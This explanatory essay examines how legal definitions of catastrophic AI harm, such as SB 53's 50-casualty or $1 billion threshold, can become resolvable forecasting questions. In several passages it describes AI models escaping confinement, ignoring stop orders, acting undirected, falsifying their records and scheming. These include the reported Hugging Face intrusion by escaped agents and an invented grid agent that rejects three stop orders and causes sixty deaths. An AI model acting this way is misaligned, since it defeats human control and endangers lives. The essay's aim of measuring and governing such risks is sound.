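In January 2025, the success of DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model, led investors to sell technology shares, and the sector lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Forecasters have asked whether this loss counts as damage caused by AI. If it does, it met most of the dollar thresholds above within a day, even though the model did not malfunction or hurt anyone.

SB 53 excludes the lost value of equity. Manifold's $1 billion market also generally excludes share-price movements, including a temporary crash caused by an AI and a fall in a company's shares after its chatbot says something embarrassing. Carlini's question has no such exclusion, but it counts damage only if the AI was legally or morally at fault. Nobody was at fault for DeepSeek being cheap, so this requirement excludes the resulting fall in share prices.

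The loss-of-control market is less clear. It counts "economic harm from market disruptions", and its background text mentions a chatbot's mistaken answer that wiped out $100 billion in shareholder value. The DeepSeek sell-off would still not qualify, since no AI lost control. But if a trading agent escaped its limits and caused a crash, the resolver would have to decide how much of the fall in share prices counted as damage. Prices might recover within a week, and traders who had bet on a fall would have made money.

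A question about disasters can reasonably exclude falls in share prices, because price changes mostly reflect what investors expect. A $1 trillion fall can follow news that is good for everyone except the companies' owners. The exclusion would miss some real harm, such as a crash that bankrupts pension funds, but a separate question about financial crises could measure that.

Lost business is harder to leave out. The Manifold market lists as a qualifying example a cyberattack that causes a significant outage of a service like Gmail, but it gives no method for pricing the outage. If a billion people lost email for an hour, valuing each person's loss at just $1 would reach the threshold.

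### Where the statutory figures came from

The text of SB 1047 gives no reason for its $500 million damage threshold, and the bill set no number for casualties. SB 53 more or less began with a casualty figure and a different damage figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

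By September, legislators had lowered the casualty figure to more than 50 and removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed 13 changes made to address opposition, and the move from 100 to 50 is not among them. This makes sense because a lower threshold covers more disasters and was unlikely to please the bill's opponents, but it leaves the reason for the change unexplained. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of the bill written while it was pending, gives no reason for the casualty or dollar figures either.

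The first RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set thresholds of 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, almost the same as those in California's July text. One state may have borrowed from the other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that New York later replaced its version with California's. New York's figure of 50 therefore comes from California, but the origin of California's figure is unclear.

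Forecasters used the combination of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage long before either state did. It appears in the draft from the 2021 forum discussion. Nothing suggests that legislators copied it, and both numbers are round enough that several people could have picked them independently.

Other people now borrow these figures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers needed a definition of "severe harm", which the company hadn't supplied. They looked at the amended RAISE Act and at a British government scale that defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, and settled on $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Such borrowing can give a number authority even if no one has shown that it marks a natural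 boundary.

### How much the figure changes the forecast

A simple model illustrates how much the choice between thresholds of 50 and 100 might matter. If the sizes of AI disasters follow a power law, the chance of a disaster exceeding size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*a*, where *a* is the tail exponent. A small exponent means that very large disasters are relatively common. Doubling the threshold from 50 to 100 divides the chance of exceeding it by 2 to the power *a*.

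The table starts from an invented 4% chance of a disaster with more than 50 casualties.

| Casualties | Tail exponent 0.5 | Tail exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 4% | 4% |
| More than 100 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.04% |

California's change from 100 to 50 raised the chance by about 40% if the exponent is 0.5, and almost tripled it if the exponent is 1.5. Forecasters often disagree about AI risk by far more than that, so the choice between 50 and 100 is probably not worth a long argument, but the choice between 50 and 1,000 is, especially for anyone who accepts the larger exponent.

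Too few AI disasters have occurred to measure the exponent, but forecasts can imply one. In a November 2025 copy of the dschwarz and will_aldred page, forecasters gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and 40% to one that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. At probabilities this high, their ratio isn't the ratio of expected events, because more than one such event could happen. If events are independent, an 80% chance of at least one corresponds to about 1.6 expected events, and a 40% chance to about 0.5.

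The larger disasters are therefore about three times rarer. If events would cross the threshold mainly through deaths, the threshold rose tenfold, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. If they would cross it mainly through dollar damage, the threshold rose two-hundredfold and the exponent is only about 0.2. Either exponent means that these forecasters expect a large share of AI disasters to be enormous, or that they gave little thought to how the two questions fit together.

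### Injuries and yearly totals

Whether a threshold includes injuries can matter more than whether it is 50 or 100. The California committee's summaries of SB 53 refer to "more than 50 deaths", although the definition in the same document counts deaths and serious injuries together. An accident that seriously injured four people for each one it killed would exceed SB 53's threshold with 11 deaths, but would have to kill 51 people to exceed a threshold that counted only deaths. At that ratio, under the power-law model, including injuries makes the threshold about 2.2 times as likely to be exceeded with an exponent of 0.5, and 11 times as likely with an exponent of 1.5.

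The ratio of injuries to deaths varies greatly between disasters. High-speed airliner crashes leave few survivors, while the Boston Marathon bombing injured more than 80 people for each person it killed. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series that counts only deaths. Counting only deaths makes the answer easier to check, since hospitals and journalists have no common standard for a "serious" injury, but a bombing like Boston's would add little to the count.

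Using a yearly total is a much bigger change, because small harms happen all the time and add up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. An AI model that increased this by 0.2% would add $1 billion in annual damage, possibly without any one attack making the news. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 per complaint.

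Anterola and colleagues compare a model's expected annual harm with SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold but acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident. Under their illustrative assumptions, a developer whose model can carry out full network intrusions would have to cut its exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, or to 0.74% to keep it below $500 million. Halving the threshold halves the permitted exposure regardless of the tail exponent.

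Carlini's question adds up all the deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault within three days, so the total could be large even if the cars made roads much safer. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or nearly 10,000 every three days. If self-driving cars did all the driving, cut deaths by 90% and were at fault in the rest, the total would be almost 1,000 deaths in any three-day period, although the cars would be saving about a million lives a year.

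The Manifold market on 1,000 deaths originally required one incident or a "clearly linked chain". In December 2025, a trader asked whether scattered deaths from a large self-driving fleet would count, and the creator said yes, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Ordinary traffic deaths could therefore resolve a question about a catastrophe. Asking about one acute disaster would avoid this. A commenter on another Manifold market proposed such a question, modelled on the September 11 attacks, which would require machine-learning systems to directly cause at least 100 deaths.

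### Do statutory figures bias forecasters?

A forecaster who reads "more than 50 deaths" may start thinking about disasters of roughly that size, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

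Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, although the product is 40,320 in either order.

Participants in these experiments estimated a quantity, whereas most questions about AI disasters call for the probability of exceeding one. Anchoring could still affect the answer indirectly. If the number in a question led a forecaster to imagine every disaster as twice as large, her probability would rise under the power-law model by a factor of 1.4 with an exponent of 0.5, or 2.8 with an exponent of 1.5. Halving the threshold would have the same effect. But people who forecast for years and see one another's reasoning might be less suggestible than someone guessing once about a fact they don't know.

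Any threshold could anchor forecasters, including one the question writer made up. An objection specific to statutory figures would have to be that they anchor people more strongly because they look like official estimates of how bad an AI disaster would be. That is plausible, though the random wheel anchored people without having any authority. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing forecasters the same figure with and without its legal source.

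There is better evidence that the list of possible answers affects forecasts. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues divided the same outcomes into different ranges and let people trade on them. Prices leaned towards being equal across the ranges, so splitting a range in two raised the combined price of its parts. They found this in the laboratory and in a several-week field experiment on basketball and football results.

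The Manifold version of Carlini's question may show the same pattern. In December 2025 it gave 5% each to 1,000–10,000 deaths, 10,000–100,000 deaths, and more than 100,000 deaths (or the equivalent in billions of dollars). These three outcomes are unlikely to be exactly equally probable. Very few people had traded, however, so the equal prices may only mean that nobody had corrected them.

### The case for shared figures

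Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to adopt common minimum thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies now set their own, often with private tests. As a result, a company with strict rules faces pressure to match a laxer competitor, and outsiders can't tell whether two companies are making similar promises. Forecasters have the same difficulty with comparisons.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of mass deaths from AI. One member cited Metaculus forecasts of a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 25% chance that it would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. Neither forecast matched the size and date of the event the group was considering, so the member had to guess how to interpolate between them. Members' estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

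When questions use matching casualty and damage figures, readers can compare the forecasts without converting the numbers. In October 2025, Manifold traders gave a 71% chance to an AI incident causing $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths by the end of 2030, close to the 80% on Metaculus for a similar threshold and a slightly later deadline. The questions word the causal requirement differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

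If forecasting questions used the statutory figure, legislators could compare the risk summary a company publishes under SB 53 with an outside estimate, and see whether that estimate changed after they changed the law. They couldn't do that with a forecast for 1,000 deaths unless they also knew the tail exponent.

A question can use other figures alongside a shared one. The proposed Metaculus question *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously* has five thresholds, from 100 to 1 million deaths, and adding one at 50 would be easy. Using several thresholds shows how quickly forecasters think the risk falls as the death toll rises, and it exposes careless answers. On one set of Manifold markets, traders at one point gave AI a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people but only a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000.

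## Turning a legal definition into a question that can be resolved

None of the legal definitions works as a forecasting question in its original form. The table compares them on the five tests of coverage, causation, threshold, visibility and timing.

| Definition | Coverage | Causation | Threshold | Visibility | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical harm (SB 1047) | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some derivatives | "Caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties (no number given) or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million | No official record | Vetoed in 2024 |
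| Critical harm (first RAISE Act) | Similar, plus some models distilled from them | "Caused or materially enabled" | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No official record | In force for eight days in March 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | "Materially contribute" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in a single incident | No official finding required | California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 |
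| Critical safety incident (same states) | The same models | Differs between the four kinds of incident | From no injury at all up to the figures for catastrophic risk | Confidential reports and anonymized annual summaries | First summary due in January 2027 |
| Serious incident (EU) | AI systems of any size, though companies have to report only some of them | "Directly or indirectly" | One death, or one serious harm of another kind | Confidential reports, with no published total required | Most reporting starts in December 2027 or later |

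Legislators wrote all five definitions to set companies' duties. Each depends on a judgement about what caused the harm. The company usually makes that judgement first and in private, so the public may never learn that an event met the definition. The definitions also differ in ways that affect what kind of question a writer can build. Four of the terms describe events, but a catastrophic risk can exist without ever hurting anyone. A single death is enough to meet the EU definition, while both versions of critical harm require a disaster. The American laws apply to developers of very large models, whereas most of the European reporting duties depend on what a product is used for.

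### From a risk to an event

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is the best starting point, because it has numerical thresholds and three states have adopted it. Copied almost directly, it gives this question:

> Before 2030, will a frontier model pose a foreseeable and material risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident?

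Such a risk may exist already, so the writer has to change the question to one about harm:

> Will a frontier model materially contribute, through a foreseeable risk, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident before 2030?

The new version does not count disasters that are prevented. If police arrested a group the day before it planned to release a toxin that a model had helped design, the risk would have been real, but the question would resolve as no. The law is meant to prevent disasters, so this is a large departure from it. Any question about events has the same gap.

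The word "foreseeable" is still a problem. A writer could replace it with a requirement that the developer had published a warning about that kind of harm, which a resolver could check. But that would exclude any disaster involving a developer that never published warnings. Dropping the word is better, even though the question will then include disasters nobody expected.

Question writers can turn "materially contributing" into a test based on what investigators write. Investigators often list an accident's causes and contributing factors, as the National Transportation Safety Board did after the Uber crash.

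> Will investigators name a frontier model's conduct as a cause of or contributing factor in a single incident before 2030 that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss?

This test is looser than the law's because investigators sometimes list factors that made little difference. A stricter version would require them to conclude that the harm would have stayed below the threshold without the model, but they often don't address that in their reports.

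SB 53 also limits the model's conduct to weapons help, evading control, and unsupervised cyberattacks or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. The crimes depend on a state of mind. California treats some killings as murder if the killer knew an act endangered life and did it anyway, and a model's records might show something similar. The writer can replace the law's list with this one:

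> The model must have done at least one of the following:
> - given expert-level help making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
> - carried out a cyberattack, stolen or extorted property, or done something its records show it had identified as a danger to life, without any person directing or approving it;
> - kept acting after receiving an order to stop from its developer or user, or escaped the computers they had confined it to.

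The replacement leaves out assaults that the model did not expect to endanger life. It also relies on records, which a model may falsify.

### Whose findings count

"Investigators" could mean anyone from a federal agency to a blogger, so the criteria have to narrow it:

> A finding counts if it appears in a published report by a government investigator, regulator, public health agency or coroner, in a court ruling made after weighing the evidence, or in a public admission by the model's developer. Accusations, including complaints filed in court, do not count.

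A developer's admission is good evidence because it usually harms the developer's interests. The company that was using the model is a less reliable source, since blaming an AI tool may be less embarrassing than admitting to poor security.

Waiting for an official investigation makes the question slower to resolve. A developer must report an incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, long before an investigation would normally finish. The resolver also can't use evidence that only the state has seen.

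### Exclusions and damage

The writer should replace "frontier model" with "AI model", defined as software trained on data and not written entirely by hand, because the computing threshold is hard for outsiders to check and the legal category may change. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering whether outsiders can verify which models it covers. The broader term also includes disasters from small models that the law does not cover, so the forecast no longer measures only the danger that SB 53 addresses.

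A forecasting question should drop SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information, because a resolver can't determine what a terrorist might have found elsewhere. It should also change the exclusion for lawful activity of the US federal government, which in a worldwide question would treat an American military strike differently from a French one. Excluding all acts by armed forces in an armed conflict is more consistent, though it removes some foreign attacks that the statute doesn't exclude.

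The terms for harm then need definitions that SB 53 doesn't supply:

> A serious injury is one that requires at least one night in hospital. Property loss is the cost of repairing or replacing damaged property, plus the value of stolen property at the time of the theft, without deducting any recovery, insurance or compensation. It excludes falls in share prices, lost sales and legal penalties. If estimates differ, the resolver uses the most recent official one. A single incident includes only harm from acts within a single seven-day period, though the harm itself may occur later.

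The seven-day limit is arbitrary. A court could treat a two-week attack as one incident, but the attack would count under this question only if the harm from a single week passed the threshold. The question's last sentence matters for biological weapons because one release could kill people for months. The dollar threshold doesn't need to be adjusted for inflation over three years, and SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion figure either.

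### The deadline and late evidence

In a forecasting question, "before 2030" could be the deadline for the disaster or for the proof of it. A dispute on Polymarket in June 2026 shows that this kind of ambiguity can cost traders money. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. It sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and the market resolved as no.

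Cross points out in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the original rule referred only to a sale by the deadline. Versions of the market with later deadlines resolved as yes because of the same sale. The traders who objected had the better reading of the rule, but one more sentence in the rule would have prevented the argument.

Researchers can reasonably use the date of disclosure for other purposes. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule, since prices can respond only to what traders know. A question about AI disasters should use the date of the disaster:

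> The incident must begin between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 (UTC). A finding counts if it is public by December 31, 2031. If the harm has passed the threshold but no finding settles the model's role by then, the resolver decides what is more likely than not.

Two years would have been enough for the federal investigation of the Uber crash, which took 611 days, but not for the Tesla verdict. A platform that wants to score forecasters sooner could resolve the question provisionally at the start of 2030 and correct it later. Metaculus allows question writers to specify this kind of re-resolution. Correcting a resolution would be harder on a market that had already paid out real money.

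The law may change before 2030. Because the question now contains its own definitions, it needs only a sentence stating that later amendments to SB 53 do not affect it. The drawback is that the statute's definitions could then differ from the question's, and officials could count events that do not qualify under the question.

The finished question also needs a title that gives a fair idea of its limits:

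> Will an AI model help cause an incident in 2027–2029 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property loss, through assistance with weapons, an undirected attack or loss of control?

### Four events

The two incidents of 2026 happened before the window opens, but they can still test the wording. The other two events are invented.

In the first case, an AI agent is balancing the supply of a regional power grid during a cold spell in December 2029. It cuts off a city, then rejects three orders from the operators to stop and restore power. Sixty people die. In February 2031, the energy regulator publishes a report that lists the agent's conduct as a contributing factor, along with an old relay and an understaffed control room.

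In the second, copies of an AI agent steal an average of $3,000 from each of 400,000 people over ten months in 2028, without anyone directing them to. The thefts total $1.2 billion, but only about $28 million in a typical week.

| Event | Harm above the threshold? | Listed conduct? | Single incident? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Binance theft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
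| Grid failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Series of small thefts | Only in total | Yes | No | No |

The Hugging Face intrusion is easy to resolve because OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped and the harm was far below the threshold. The Binance theft is easier to resolve than it was under SB 53 because a resolver no longer needs to know how large the model behind the exchange's AI tool was or whose oversight the law refers to. People directed the theft, so the answer is no unless an investigation shows that the tool acted on its own.

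The question resolves as yes for the grid failure, though more than a year after the blackout. If it had required a finding by the end of 2029, it would have resolved as no despite the same deaths. Under SB 53 itself, lawyers could argue about the size of the model and how much the relay had mattered.

If the agent had only misjudged demand, and had stopped when ordered to, the question would resolve the other way. Sixty people would still be dead, but the list of conduct does not include mistakes like this. Many readers would find that result absurd, with some reason. The writer should keep the list only if the question is meant to forecast the disasters SB 53 describes, rather than AI disasters in general.

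The seven-day limit excludes the thefts, which seems faithful to a law that legislators deliberately narrowed to a "single incident". A question writer who cares about accumulated losses should write a separate question about the total over twelve months.

### Who settles the hard cases

The criteria still leave some decisions to a resolver, such as how to resolve the question if 200 people die and no official explains what the AI did. The resolver could be a person, an organisation or a panel. The writer could also add more sources, in order of priority, so that fewer cases need a judgement.

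Disputes over outcomes are rare on Polymarket. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. But most of those questions were presumably much simpler than one about the cause of an AI disaster.

Better wording will not remove every dispute. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested how well AI models could predict, from a market's rules, whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports, incomplete evidence and late official confirmation. That may go too far, because the models could have missed problems in the wording. One of the paper's own examples is a market with over $200 million in trading that depended on whether the Ukrainian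 president's jacket was part of a "suit".

**A single resolver** is fast and consistent. The exchange Kalshi decides outcomes itself, using the contract's rules and named source. This can take from one hour to more than twelve after a market closes, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Forecasters can study a single resolver's past decisions, and they know who is responsible for a bad one. A single resolver is also less likely to give the same word different meanings across related questions.

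The weakness is that the resolution depends on one party's reading. In February 2026, Kalshi had a market on when Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After his assassination, traders who had predicted his departure expected to be paid in full. Kalshi instead settled at the last price before his death, citing an exclusion for death in the market's rules, and DL News reports that its chief executive apologised to users. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes how the exchange then moved to add the practice to its general rulebook. Kalshi's decision had a basis in its rules, but the exclusion surprised people because death is one of the most obvious ways for a leader to leave office. The AI question's exclusion of honest errors could surprise forecasters in the same way, so its title lists the conduct that counts.

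An expert panel can judge causation when no official will. Its members could read a forensic report, question engineers and estimate what would have happened without the AI. The panel must also reach a decision, whereas most agencies that receive AI incident reports have no duty to. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be among the 1% with the most impact, so a question about mass deaths from AI would be a good candidate.

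Polymarket illustrates the risks of concentrated voting power and conflicts of interest when a group decides the outcome. Anyone can challenge a proposed outcome there, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote, with more tokens giving more votes. Cross cites a Bloomberg analysis in which nine accounts held about half of all the tokens that had voted on Polymarket disputes over three years. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal finding that some voters had bet on the markets they were judging. A panel for an AI question should therefore have named members with no bets on the outcome and no financial interest in an AI company, and it should publish its reasons.

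It would also help if the panel ruled on test cases, such as the four events above, before the question opened. Forecasters would then have some evidence of how the members read "directed or approved", and the question writer could fix any wording the panel disagreed on.

AI models might assist the panel by collecting evidence and drafting opinions. In Wen and colleagues' study, the best model agreed with the token holders' final decision in 89.6% of 259 disputes, though some of those decisions may have been wrong. A model made by the company under investigation would have a conflict of interest, so a platform could use models from several companies.

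**A ranked list of sources** leaves the least to discretion. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a set of rules for sports contracts, lists the sport's governing body first, then other sources "in hierarchical order", including broadcasters and news agencies. If one source shuts down or doesn't report the outcome, the resolver moves to the next. Anyone can check the answer, and the question writer can choose sources with good track records. To limit insider betting, Kalshi bans employees of a source from trading on contracts that depend on it.

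However, a chain of sources only helps if one of them addresses the question in dispute. The Strategy market also had an order of sources, with the company and public blockchain data ahead of news reports. Those sources showed that the sale had happened, but not whether a disclosure on June 1 was too late.

For an AI catastrophe, the strongest arrangement is probably a chain followed by a panel. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a similar structure in Polymarket's system, where cheap automatic acceptance handles ordinary cases and people vote only on the disputed ones. The AI question could use this clause:

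> The resolver uses the first of these that has reached a conclusion on the model's role: a government investigator or regulator, a court, the model's developer. If none has done so by December 31, 2031, a panel of five named experts decides by majority within 90 days.

The order of sources matters when they disagree. In this order, a regulator's finding that an AI agent contributed to a blackout would prevail over a developer's denial. A single resolver could still do simpler work, such as counting deaths.

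The question should also limit later clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that Polymarket's question creators had issued. Some clarifications are useful when a question runs for as long as five years, but none should apply to an incident that has already happened.

### A set of linked questions

A single question can't separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that institutions recognise it. Metaculus recommends splitting a vague question into several specific ones, and the same method works here. The four questions below cover the same years, but each relies on a different judgement:

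- **Report filed:** Will any annual summary that California issues in 2028, 2029 or 2030 count at least one critical safety incident?
- **Suit filed:** Will a US state or a national government sue an AI developer by the end of 2031 over an incident in 2027–2029 involving its model?
- **Official finding:** Will a government body or court publish findings by the end of 2031 that satisfy every condition of the finished question?
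- **Panel judgment:** Will the panel conclude that an incident satisfied those conditions? For this set, the panel rules whether or not an official source has reached a conclusion.

The pattern of answers would be more informative than any one of them.

| Report | Suit | Finding | Panel | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Companies reported deception or minor injuries, and no disaster happened |
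| No | Yes | No | No | Officials sued over a famous incident that did limited damage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A disaster happened, but the case settled or is still in court |
| No | No | No | Yes | A disaster happened outside the reach of the reporting laws, or companies failed to report it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The panel and the officials read the evidence or the conditions differently |

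The second pattern resembles what happened after the Hugging Face intrusion, when California sued OpenAI over an incident that a state official had judged to be below the reporting threshold. Someone who looked only at lawsuits would have concluded that the answer was yes.

The forecasts would be useful even before the questions resolved. Suppose forecasters gave a 6% chance that a panel would judge that a disaster had occurred, and a 3% chance that an official investigation would find the same. If every official finding would also persuade the panel, the forecasters must think officials would have about a 50% chance of recognising a disaster in time. If only the second forecast rose, perhaps after a government created an AI accident investigator, that would mean forecasters expected better investigations rather than more disasters.

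Metaculus can also ask this directly through a conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the chance of an official finding if the panel says yes and if it says no. The platform annuls the half whose condition turns out to be false. If the panel has a 6% chance of saying yes, the more interesting half, which assumes a yes, has a 94% chance of being annulled, so the separate questions are probably more useful for testing forecasters' judgement.

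*Improving judgments of existential risk* argues more broadly for a portfolio of questions, because the ones that matter most to policymakers may take decades to resolve rigorously. Questions about reports and lawsuits can be resolved sooner, but the answers may change few minds about the largest risks. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer. The median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected one of the best questions to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.
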